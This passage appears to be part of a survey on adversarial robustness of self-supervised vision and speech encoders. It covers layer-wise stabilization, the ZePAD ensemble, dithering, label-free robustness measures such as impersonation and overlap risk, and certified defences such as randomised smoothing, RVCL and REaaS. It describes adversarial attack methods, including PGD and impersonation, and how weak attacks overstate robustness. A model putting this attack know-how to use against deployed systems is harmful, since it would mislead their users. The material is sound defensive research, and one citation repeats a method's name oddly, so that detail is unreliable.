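Another explanation is that the test attacks were stronger than those used in training, since fine-tuning limited perturbations to 4/255, half the size of those in the test. Doubling the attack limit greatly reduces the accuracy of adversarially trained networks. For example, RoCL's accuracy under PGD fell from 40.27% to 9.55% when Kim and colleagues doubled it. Kowalczuk and colleagues also describe generating the training perturbations with the original encoder. If their code did that, the fine-tuned encoder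 never trained on attacks aimed at itself.

So the experiment shows that this encoder is unsafe at 8/255 on all three kinds of task, but it can't show that label-free fine-tuning in general fails to transfer. Repeating it at 4/255 would be much more informative. The BYORL results, where training and testing used the same limit and a much stronger attack, suggest that robustness might transfer better than this, at least for classification.

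Kowalczuk and colleagues propose fine-tuning against several kinds of perturbation at once, and possibly for each intended task. Fine-tuning for each task would lose the main advantage of a shared robust encoder, which is that a developer can do the adversarial training once.

### Stabilising every layer

For speech systems, the final layer isn't always enough. Users commonly freeze a large encoder and learn a weighted mixture of all its layers, along with a linear classifier, and different tasks favour different depths. Mousavi, Sherafat and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Speech Foundation Models via Hierarchical Stabilization*, therefore train all the hidden layers to be stable before anyone has chosen a task.

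Let Δ_ℓ be the change that an attack causes in layer ℓ's output after averaging over time and rescaling, and let α_ℓ be the weight that a task gives that layer. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so

$$\Big\|\sum_\ell \alpha_\ell\,\Delta_\ell\Big\|_2\;\le\;\max_\ell\|\Delta_\ell\|_2$$

A mixture of layers can never move further than its least stable layer. If every layer moves by at most 0.3, so does any mixture used for a future task. But if training stabilises only the final layer, so that it moves by at most 0.1 while a middle layer still moves by 2, an equal mixture of the two could move by up to 1.05.

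Training perturbs unlabelled speech to raise a smooth version of the maximum over layers,

$$\frac1\beta\log\Big[\frac1L\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}e^{\beta d_\ell}\Big]$$

where d_ℓ is the average squared movement of layer ℓ across the frames of the recording, L is the number of layers and β sets how strongly the worst layer dominates. A second term keeps each layer's clean output close to the original encoder's. Both use a fixed scale for each layer, so training can't appear to succeed by changing the scale.

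After that, an engineer trains the layer weights and the classifier on clean labelled recordings. An optional last stage, which also needs no attacks, freezes the layer weights and adjusts only the classifier. It adds a reward for larger distances between clean recordings and the nearest decision boundary.

Mousavi and colleagues tested three encoders on four tasks: recognising spoken keywords and the speaker's intent, identity and emotion. The attacker could add a sound whose ℓ2 norm was at most about 3% of the recording's (a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 decibels), the same limit as in training. These are the results for one encoder, Wav2Vec2 Large.

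| Method | Average clean | Keywords, attacked | Intent, attacked | Speaker, attacked | Emotion, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original encoder | 86.1% | 5.5% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| FARE-style, final layer only | 82.8% | 39.7% | 36.8% | 16.0% | 9.7% |
| All layers | 84.0% | 62.2% | 61.0% | 34.8% | 26.5% |
| All layers, larger margins | 82.9% | 67.4% | 66.7% | 37.7% | 29.6% |
| Full adversarial training for each task | 81.6% | 82.9% | 77.5% | 53.0% | 38.7% |

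Stabilising all the layers gives 1.6 to 2.7 times the robust accuracy of the FARE-style method, depending on the task, and loses less clean accuracy. The extra layers seem to be the reason, because a control that stabilised only the final layer, with the rest of the training unchanged, did about as badly as the FARE-style method. This doesn't count against FARE on CLIP, because the systems FARE was built for use the encoder's output.

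Averaged over the three encoders and four tasks, stabilising the layers raised robust accuracy by 46.4 points. Adjusting the margins added another 4.0 points but lowered clean accuracy by 1.1 points. The emotion results are less impressive than they look, because a classifier that always predicted the most common of the four emotions would score at least 25% under any attack.

An encoder can also be too stable. One training variant cut the mixture's movement by 93%, compared with 82% for the full method, but it lost 20.8 points of clean accuracy and gained only 13.5 points of robust accuracy. This looks like a partial collapse, and it shows why developers can't choose between encoders by movement alone.

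This is the most demanding evaluation of any of the 2026 defences. The attackers know the encoder, the layer weights and the classifier, and run four attacks of 50 steps with two restarts. Two of the attacks target the defence directly, one by shrinking the classifier's margin and the other by moving the mixture as far as possible. A recording counts as robust only if all four attacks fail.

For keyword recognition, accuracy was 76.7% under the attack on the mixture and 67.4% under all four attacks together. That gap is much smaller than the one between 73% and 2% for DINO on CIFAR-10. Stable representations can evidently give stable labels on tasks unknown during training, at least when the parts of the representation that the task uses are stable and the attacker stays within the limit used in training. A developer who can run adversarial training for every task still does better, by about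 13 points on average.

### One defensive tuning for many tasks

ZePAD, the defence that Lei and colleagues propose, also aims to pay for adversarial training only once, but it combines several encoders and uses labels. Two public encoders, pre-trained with different self-supervised methods, receive adversarial fine-tuning on a labelled dataset. A third encoder trains on clean images only. Each has its own classifier, and ZePAD averages their predictions with weights proportional to

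$$c=m\,e^{3(m-0.5)}$$

where m is the highest probability that the classifier gives to any class. A classifier with m = 0.9 counts about six times as much as one with m = 0.5. The idea is that the clean encoder will be the more confident on ordinary images and the fine-tuned ones on attacked images.

Lei and colleagues' largest gain in robust accuracy, 73.86 points on the house-number dataset SVHN, came from fine-tuning and testing on the same dataset. To test whether fine-tuning once makes an encoder robust on many tasks, they also fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 and tested on other datasets. The table shows clean accuracy, then accuracy under AdvEncoder, an attack that needs no knowledge of the task, both averaged over 11 public encoders.

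| Task | Original encoder | ZePAD tuned on CIFAR-10 | ZePAD tuned on the task's dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| STL-10 | 82.63% / 52.03% | 84.86% / 73.19% | 82.51% / 73.13% |
| Animals10 (animal photographs) | 88.52% / 54.22% | 92.13% / 73.94% | 98.14% / 88.46% |
| GTSRB (road signs) | 79.18% / 17.22% | 83.30% / 55.00% | 94.51% / 74.93% |
| ImageNet20 (20 classes) | 63.09% / 33.15% | 65.33% / 51.34% | 73.41% / 62.48% |
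| SVHN (house numbers) | 66.41% / 13.11% | 77.12% / 59.47% | 94.59% / 86.97% |

A single tuning helps on every task and doesn't reduce average clean accuracy on any of them. It is as good as task-specific tuning only for STL-10, which again shares most of its classes with CIFAR-10. On the other tasks, its robust accuracy is 11 to 28 points lower than that of task-specific tuning. The comparison with the original encoder also gives ZePAD an advantage, because ZePAD uses three encoders instead of one.

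A larger problem is that some of the robustness might disappear if the attacker knew about the defence. When Lei and colleagues combined three encoders without any adversarial fine-tuning, accuracy on Animals10 rose from 35.46% to 59.40%, compared with 74.71% for the complete method. So about 60% of the gain came from adding encoders that the attack hadn't been designed for, and an attacker could design a new attack for all three.

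Lei and colleagues report a "white-box" test, in which the attacker has both public encoders and their pre-training data. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming an attacker with full knowledge, but this attack still doesn't follow gradients through the fine-tuned encoders and the weighted decision. Average robust accuracy was higher in this test than in the main one on four of the six datasets, including 89.10% against 86.97% on SVHN. The encoder combinations differed, but extra knowledge shouldn't make an attacker less effective, so the attack probably made poor use of it.

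ZePAD is therefore a plausible defence against ready-made attacks on public encoders, the threat Lei and colleagues set out to address. They estimate that it takes about 30% more time per image and a little over twice the memory of a single encoder. They also found that it helped with image retrieval on SVHN, but they left segmentation and object detection for later work.

### When nobody can retrain the encoder

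*Dithering Defense* dithers the input to systems such as PaliGemma instead of changing the encoder. Dithering usually rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels and passes the rounding error to neighbouring pixels, which keeps a region's average brightness about the same. With levels 32 apart, a pixel at 100 becomes 96, and its neighbours together gain the missing 4.

Rounding on this scale can erase much of the fine structure in a perturbation of a few steps. The same input works for every task, so the defence transfers without adaptation. But passing on the rounding error also preserves small changes that extend over a whole region, which an attacker can exploit.

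Such a defence needs careful testing because the gradient of a rounding step is zero almost everywhere, which gives PGD no direction to follow. An attacker who knows about the dithering can compute gradients as if the rounding step left its input unchanged. Scores can drop sharply when an attack no longer depends on the usual gradients. Huang and colleagues' input defence for MAE, for example, lost most of its apparent robustness under AutoAttack.

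## Can robustness be measured or guaranteed before the task is known?

A developer who releases an encoder can't report its robust accuracy on future tasks, because measuring it requires labels and a classifier, which the encoder's users will supply later. Testing the encoder on a familiar dataset helps only a little. When Gowal and colleagues attacked probes on a BYORL encoder, the probes lost 17% of their correct answers on CIFAR-10 but 42% on CIFAR-100.

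When the task is unknown, an obvious substitute measure of robustness is the distance that an attack moves the representation, but this distance means little unless it is compared with the typical distance between representations of different images. Suppose an attack moves encoder A's representations by 0.2 and encoder B's by 2, while two different images are typically 0.3 apart under A and 20 apart under B. B is much harder to attack, even though its representations move ten times as far. Dividing all of B's outputs by 100 would cut the movement to 0.02 without making B any more robust.

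### Displacement on a common scale

One remedy is to scale every representation to length 1. *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) does this and compares three measures of how widely the representations of altered copies of one image spread out. The cosine metric is (1 − c)/2, where c is the lowest cosine similarity between any two of these representations. The Euclidean metric is half the largest distance between any two of them. *DivergenceRadius* is the radius of the smallest ball that contains them all. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and a higher value means less robustness.

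Liu and colleagues want a metric to reach 1 whenever the representations add up to zero, since they then have no overall direction. Only DivergenceRadius does so. For example, if three copies have representations 120 degrees apart on a circle, the lowest cosine similarity is −0.5, so the cosine metric is 0.75 and the Euclidean metric is 0.87, while DivergenceRadius is 1. The cosine and Euclidean metrics carry the same information, because the Euclidean value is always the square root of the cosine value. In the experiments, the cosine metric and DivergenceRadius led to the same conclusions.

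The researchers tested six CLIP and DINOv2 encoders on images altered by ordinary edits rather than attacks. They used nine kinds of edit, including JPEG compression, blur and contrast changes, each at five strengths. Glass blurring lowered a CLIP classifier's ImageNet accuracy from 68.4% to 59.0% and a DINOv2 probe's from 86.6% to 82.9%. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as DivergenceRadius rose, and a line fitted to half the images predicted accuracy on the other half well. But fitting the line requires labels and a classifier, so a developer can't predict accuracy from DivergenceRadius alone.

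There is little reason to expect the same line to hold under attack, because the direction in which the representation moves then matters as well as how far it moves. For example, Kowalczuk and colleagues' DINO probe did far worse when the attack targeted the classifier than when it moved the representation as far as possible.

Normalizing representations to length 1 also solves only part of the scale problem. Pulfer and colleagues noted that some encoders' representations all point in nearly the same direction. A small movement can then be large compared with the distance between two images' representations. Under JPEG compression, the average DivergenceRadius was 0.038 for a DINOv2 encoder and 0.084 for a CLIP encoder of the same size. Whether DINOv2 is more stable depends partly on how far apart each encoder places different images.

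### Impersonation

Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022), in *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, take a more informative approach by comparing a representation's movement with the distances between images. They consider an attacker who has access to a public encoder but not to the private classifier built on it. In an attack they call *impersonation*, the attacker perturbs one image until its representation resembles that of a chosen target image. If a cat's representation ends up close enough to a dog's, the classifier will probably label the cat a dog.

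Their label-free measures use two versions of PGD. An untargeted attack moves an image's representation as far as possible from its starting point, and a targeted attack moves it towards another image's. For example, suppose an encoder outputs a single number, and four images have representations 0, 2, 6 and 10. If an attacker can move each by 1.5, the untargeted attack could move them to 1.5, 0.5, 7.5 and 8.5.

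| Measure | What it computes | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Universal quantile | Share of clean image pairs that are no further apart than the attack moved the representation | 0% |
| Relative quantile | Distance from an attacked image to its target, as a share of the original distance | 25% when the image at 0 imitates the one at 2 |
| Breakaway risk | Chance that an attacked image is closer to another random image than to its own clean version | 2 of 12 cases, or 17% |
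| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | Share of attacked images whose nearest clean image is still their own | 50% |
| Overlap risk | Chance that, when an attacker moves two images towards each other, the second image's attacked copy is closer to the first clean image than the first image's own attacked copy is | 1 of 6 pairs, or 17% |
| Adversarial margin | The difference between the two distances used for overlap risk, divided by the distance between the clean images | Median of 0.375 |

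To calculate the margin for the images at 0 and 2, we move a copy of each towards the other, to 1.5 and 0.5. The second image's copy is 0.5 from the first clean image, and the first image's copy is 1.5 from it, so the margin is (0.5 − 1.5)/2 = −0.5. A negative margin means that the pair overlaps. For the images at 6 and 10, the margin is (2.5 − 1.5)/4 = 0.25.

Half the attacked images are now closest to the wrong image, even though the universal quantile of 0% makes this encoder look perfectly robust. The images at 0 and 2 are unusually close together, which an average over all pairs does not reveal. Petrov and Kwiatkowska therefore add measures that depend on an image's neighbours.

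Multiplying every representation by ten leaves all six measures unchanged. Stretching only one of several coordinates would change them, even though a linear probe could undo the stretch. The measures also count an attack as successful if it makes the representation of one aeroplane image resemble that of another, which need not affect a classifier.

Breakaway risks look tiny because they average over a huge number of images. SimCLR's risk was 0.039% on PASS, a collection of about 1.4 million photographs, which means that on average about 560 other photographs were closer to an attacked image than its own original was. Nearest-neighbour accuracy was only 0.1%.

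### Do these measures predict downstream robustness?

Petrov and Kwiatkowska also tested impersonation directly. They perturbed images of cats to resemble dogs, and vice versa, then counted how often a linear probe not used in the attack misclassified them.

The label-free measures were poor at ranking ordinary encoders on this test. Among seven ResNet-50s, one of them supervised, the self-supervised AMDIM had the lowest overlap risk (34%) but the highest impersonation rate after 50 attack steps (91%). MoCo v2 had the lowest impersonation rate (76%) despite an overlap risk of 92%. The rank correlation with impersonation rate was about −0.3 for overlap risk and −0.1 for breakaway risk, while a good predictor would be close to 1. Seven encoders are too few to show that the measures are useless, but these results don't support using them to choose an encoder.

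A better test is whether the measures detect the effect of adversarial training. The researchers fine-tuned MoCo v2 and a MoCo v3 transformer without labels for ten passes through ImageNet, using attacks on the contrastive loss.

| Measure | MoCo v2 | MoCo v2, fine-tuned | MoCo v3 | MoCo v3, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakaway risk | 0.254% | 0.000% | 0.230% | 0.285% |
| Nearest-neighbour accuracy | 0.0% | 64.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
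| Overlap risk | 91.8% | 0.0% | 62.8% | 4.4% |
| Impersonation rate, 10 steps | 62.8% | 54.6% | 52.4% | 76.0% |
| Impersonation rate, 50 steps | 76.4% | 71.9% | 90.2% | 95.4% |

Overlap risk fell almost to zero for both encoders, but impersonation became only slightly harder for MoCo v2 and became easier for MoCo v3. Breakaway risk was a better guide to impersonation, since it fell for MoCo v2 and rose for MoCo v3. Petrov and Kwiatkowska suggest that the learning rate may have been too low for MoCo v3, which is a transformer. They also found that successful perturbations of the fine-tuned MoCo v2 looked less like noise and sometimes resembled features of the target animal, so a person might notice them.

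The attack used to measure overlap risk may have been too weak. It took ten steps of 0.001 on a scale from 0 to 1, so it could change each pixel value by at most about 2.6 brightness levels from its random starting point, although the nominal limit was almost 13. The paper's impersonation examples used steps ten times as large. Like robust accuracy, a label-free measure that relies on PGD can therefore overstate robustness when the attack is weak.

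Results for a frozen encoder may also be of little use for predicting its robustness after fine-tuning. The masked autoencoder MAE had the lowest overlap risk of any ordinary encoder in the study, at 19.8%, and the lowest impersonation rate after ten steps. But MAE was the most fragile network in Huang and colleagues' comparison, where each network had been fine-tuned with labels.

### Proof instead of attack

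A *certificate* is a proof that no perturbation smaller than a stated radius can change a particular outcome. The true safe radius may be larger than the proven one, so a certificate can understate robustness, whereas testing with attacks can overstate it. If the outcome is a label, the certificate shows only that the label is stable, and the label may still be wrong.

*Randomised smoothing* gives such a proof for almost any classifier. It adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to an image many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. A small perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies only slightly, which limits how much the vote can change. If the winning label has a probability of at least p, where p is above one half, then no perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

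$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can change the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33 = 0.58. The proof holds with high probability rather than certainty, because p is an estimate from random samples.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska used noise with σ = 0.25, 100,000 noisy copies per image and an error probability of 0.1%. The largest radius these settings can certify is about 0.95, even if every copy gets the same label. Spread evenly over a 224×224 colour image, a perturbation of that length changes each colour value by only about 0.6 of a step on the 0–255 scale.

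Fine-tuning raised the average certified radius from 0.56 to 0.78 for MoCo v2 and from 0.13 to 0.39 for MoCo v3, but it also made MoCo v3 easier to impersonate. These results can both hold because the certificate covers much smaller perturbations than the attack and applies to the smoothed classifier, while the attack targeted the ordinary one.

This certificate still needs a classifier to produce the votes. *Center smoothing*, which Kumar and Goldstein introduced in 2021, applies the idea to an encoder. It looks for a small ball containing at least half of the noisy copies' representations and uses the ball's centre as the image's representation. It then bounds how far an attacker can move that centre. To get a guarantee about labels, a user would have to build the classifier on the smoothed representation and check that its margin is larger than the bound.

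### Certifying that an image stays recognisable

Another option is to certify the task that contrastive training sets, which is to tell one image from another. Wang and Liu (2022), in *Robustness Verification for Contrastive Learning*, do this with a method called RVCL. For an image x⁺ and a negative image x⁻, they call the encoder verified at radius ε if every image x within ε of x⁺, under the ℓ∞ norm, has a representation more similar to that of x⁺ than to that of x⁻. With cosine similarity, the condition is

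$$\Big(\frac{f(x^+)}{\|f(x^+)\|}-\frac{f(x^-)}{\|f(x^-)\|}\Big)\cdot f(x)>0$$

The expression in brackets is a fixed vector, so the condition can be checked by adding one linear layer to the encoder and verifying that its output stays positive. Existing tools for verifying classifiers can do this by tracking upper and lower bounds on the values in each layer, which gives a lower bound on the final output. A binary search then finds the *certified radius*, the largest ε at which that bound is still positive. The encoder's true *robust radius* may be larger, but finding it exactly is intractable for large networks. Wang and Liu average the certified radius over many images and negatives to get one score for the encoder, without using labels or attacks.

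They also prove, in a simplified two-class setting, that the encoder's robust radius is an upper bound on the downstream classifier's. The proof uses extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest and smallest values in a sample. The bound can't hold for every pair of images, because an attack that makes one aeroplane resemble another may leave the label unchanged.

An upper bound also can't guarantee that a classifier is robust. Suppose the representations of x⁺ and x⁻ point at 0 and 60 degrees. RVCL's condition holds until the attack turns the representation of x⁺ past 30 degrees, but a classifier with a boundary at 10 degrees would change its label once the representation passed 10 degrees. A low score may reflect either a fragile encoder or loose bounds.

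Wang and Liu tested RVCL on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their 2023 extension, *RVCL*, adds a probabilistic version. *Certifiably Robust Graph Contrastive Learning* (2023) adapts the idea to graph neural networks. It certifies that an input still counts as the positive after an attacker makes a limited number of changes, and addresses how to extend the certificate to downstream tasks.

### Certificates from an encoder service

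Certifying a label requires knowing both how far the representation can move and how much movement the classifier can tolerate. Different parties may hold these two facts. A company might host an encoder and keep its weights private, while its customers send it images and train their own classifiers on the representations it returns. Qu, Jia and Gong (2023) designed *REaaS* ("Robust Encoder as a Service") for this situation.

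The customer computes a radius R_F for an image, the distance its representation can move without changing the classifier's label. For a linear probe, this is the margin described earlier. The customer sends the image and R_F to the company, which returns an input radius R. No perturbation with ℓ2 length below R can move the representation by R_F or more, so none can change the label. The company doesn't need to know the task or see the classifier.

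To find R, the company runs a binary search over possible radii. For each candidate, a verification method called CROWN finds the lowest and highest possible changes, Lᵢ and Uᵢ, in each coordinate of the representation. The company accepts the candidate if

$$\sqrt{\sum_i \max(L_i^2,\,U_i^2)}\;<\;R_F$$

Suppose one coordinate can change by anywhere from −0.2 to 0.3 and another by anywhere from −0.4 to 0.1. The bound is then √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5. A customer whose R_F is 0.6 gets a certificate at this perturbation radius, but the company must try a smaller radius for a customer whose R_F is 0.45. The smaller radius may be more cautious than necessary, because perhaps no single perturbation can push both coordinates to their extremes.

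Qu and colleagues also train encoders that are easier to certify. They add the product of the layers' *spectral norms* to MoCo's loss as a penalty. A layer's spectral norm is the most that it can stretch a vector, so the product limits how far any perturbation can move the representation. Shrinking the encoder's outputs would reduce the penalty but wouldn't increase the certified radius, because R_F would shrink as well.

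The table gives average certified radii for encoders pre-trained on Tiny-ImageNet without labels. In the first three rows, the customer smooths only the classifier, by adding noise to the representations, and the company converts the result with REaaS. In the last row, the customer smooths the whole system by adding noise to the images.

| Encoder and method | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
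| Ordinary MoCo, REaaS | 0.020 | 0.011 | 0.015 |
| RoCL, REaaS | 0.024 | 0.014 | 0.020 |
| MoCo with the spectral-norm penalty, REaaS | 0.171 | 0.275 | 0.143 |
| Ordinary MoCo, whole system smoothed | 0.157 | 0.226 | 0.134 |

REaaS certifies a radius about 7 to 20 times as large for the encoder trained with the penalty as for RoCL. But CROWN's bounds may be very loose for an encoder trained without the penalty, so the new encoder isn't necessarily that much more robust than RoCL. For example, ordinary MoCo's certified radius on CIFAR-10 is 0.020 with REaaS but 0.157 when the customer smooths the whole system. Some of that increase comes from the noise, which makes the smoothed system more stable than the original.

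The larger benefit of REaaS is efficiency. It took one query for each training image and two for each test image, while smoothing the whole system took 25 and 100,000. The company's computation time per test image fell from about 73 seconds to about one second.

Even the best radii are small. A perturbation of length 0.171, spread evenly, changes each value of a CIFAR-10 image by about 0.8 of a brightness step, and the usual ℓ2 limit of 128/255 is nearly three times as long. Certifying larger encoders would also take much more computation, because in theory the computation for each step of the binary search grows with the cube of the widest layer's width. The encoders in these experiments processed images of only 32×32 pixels.
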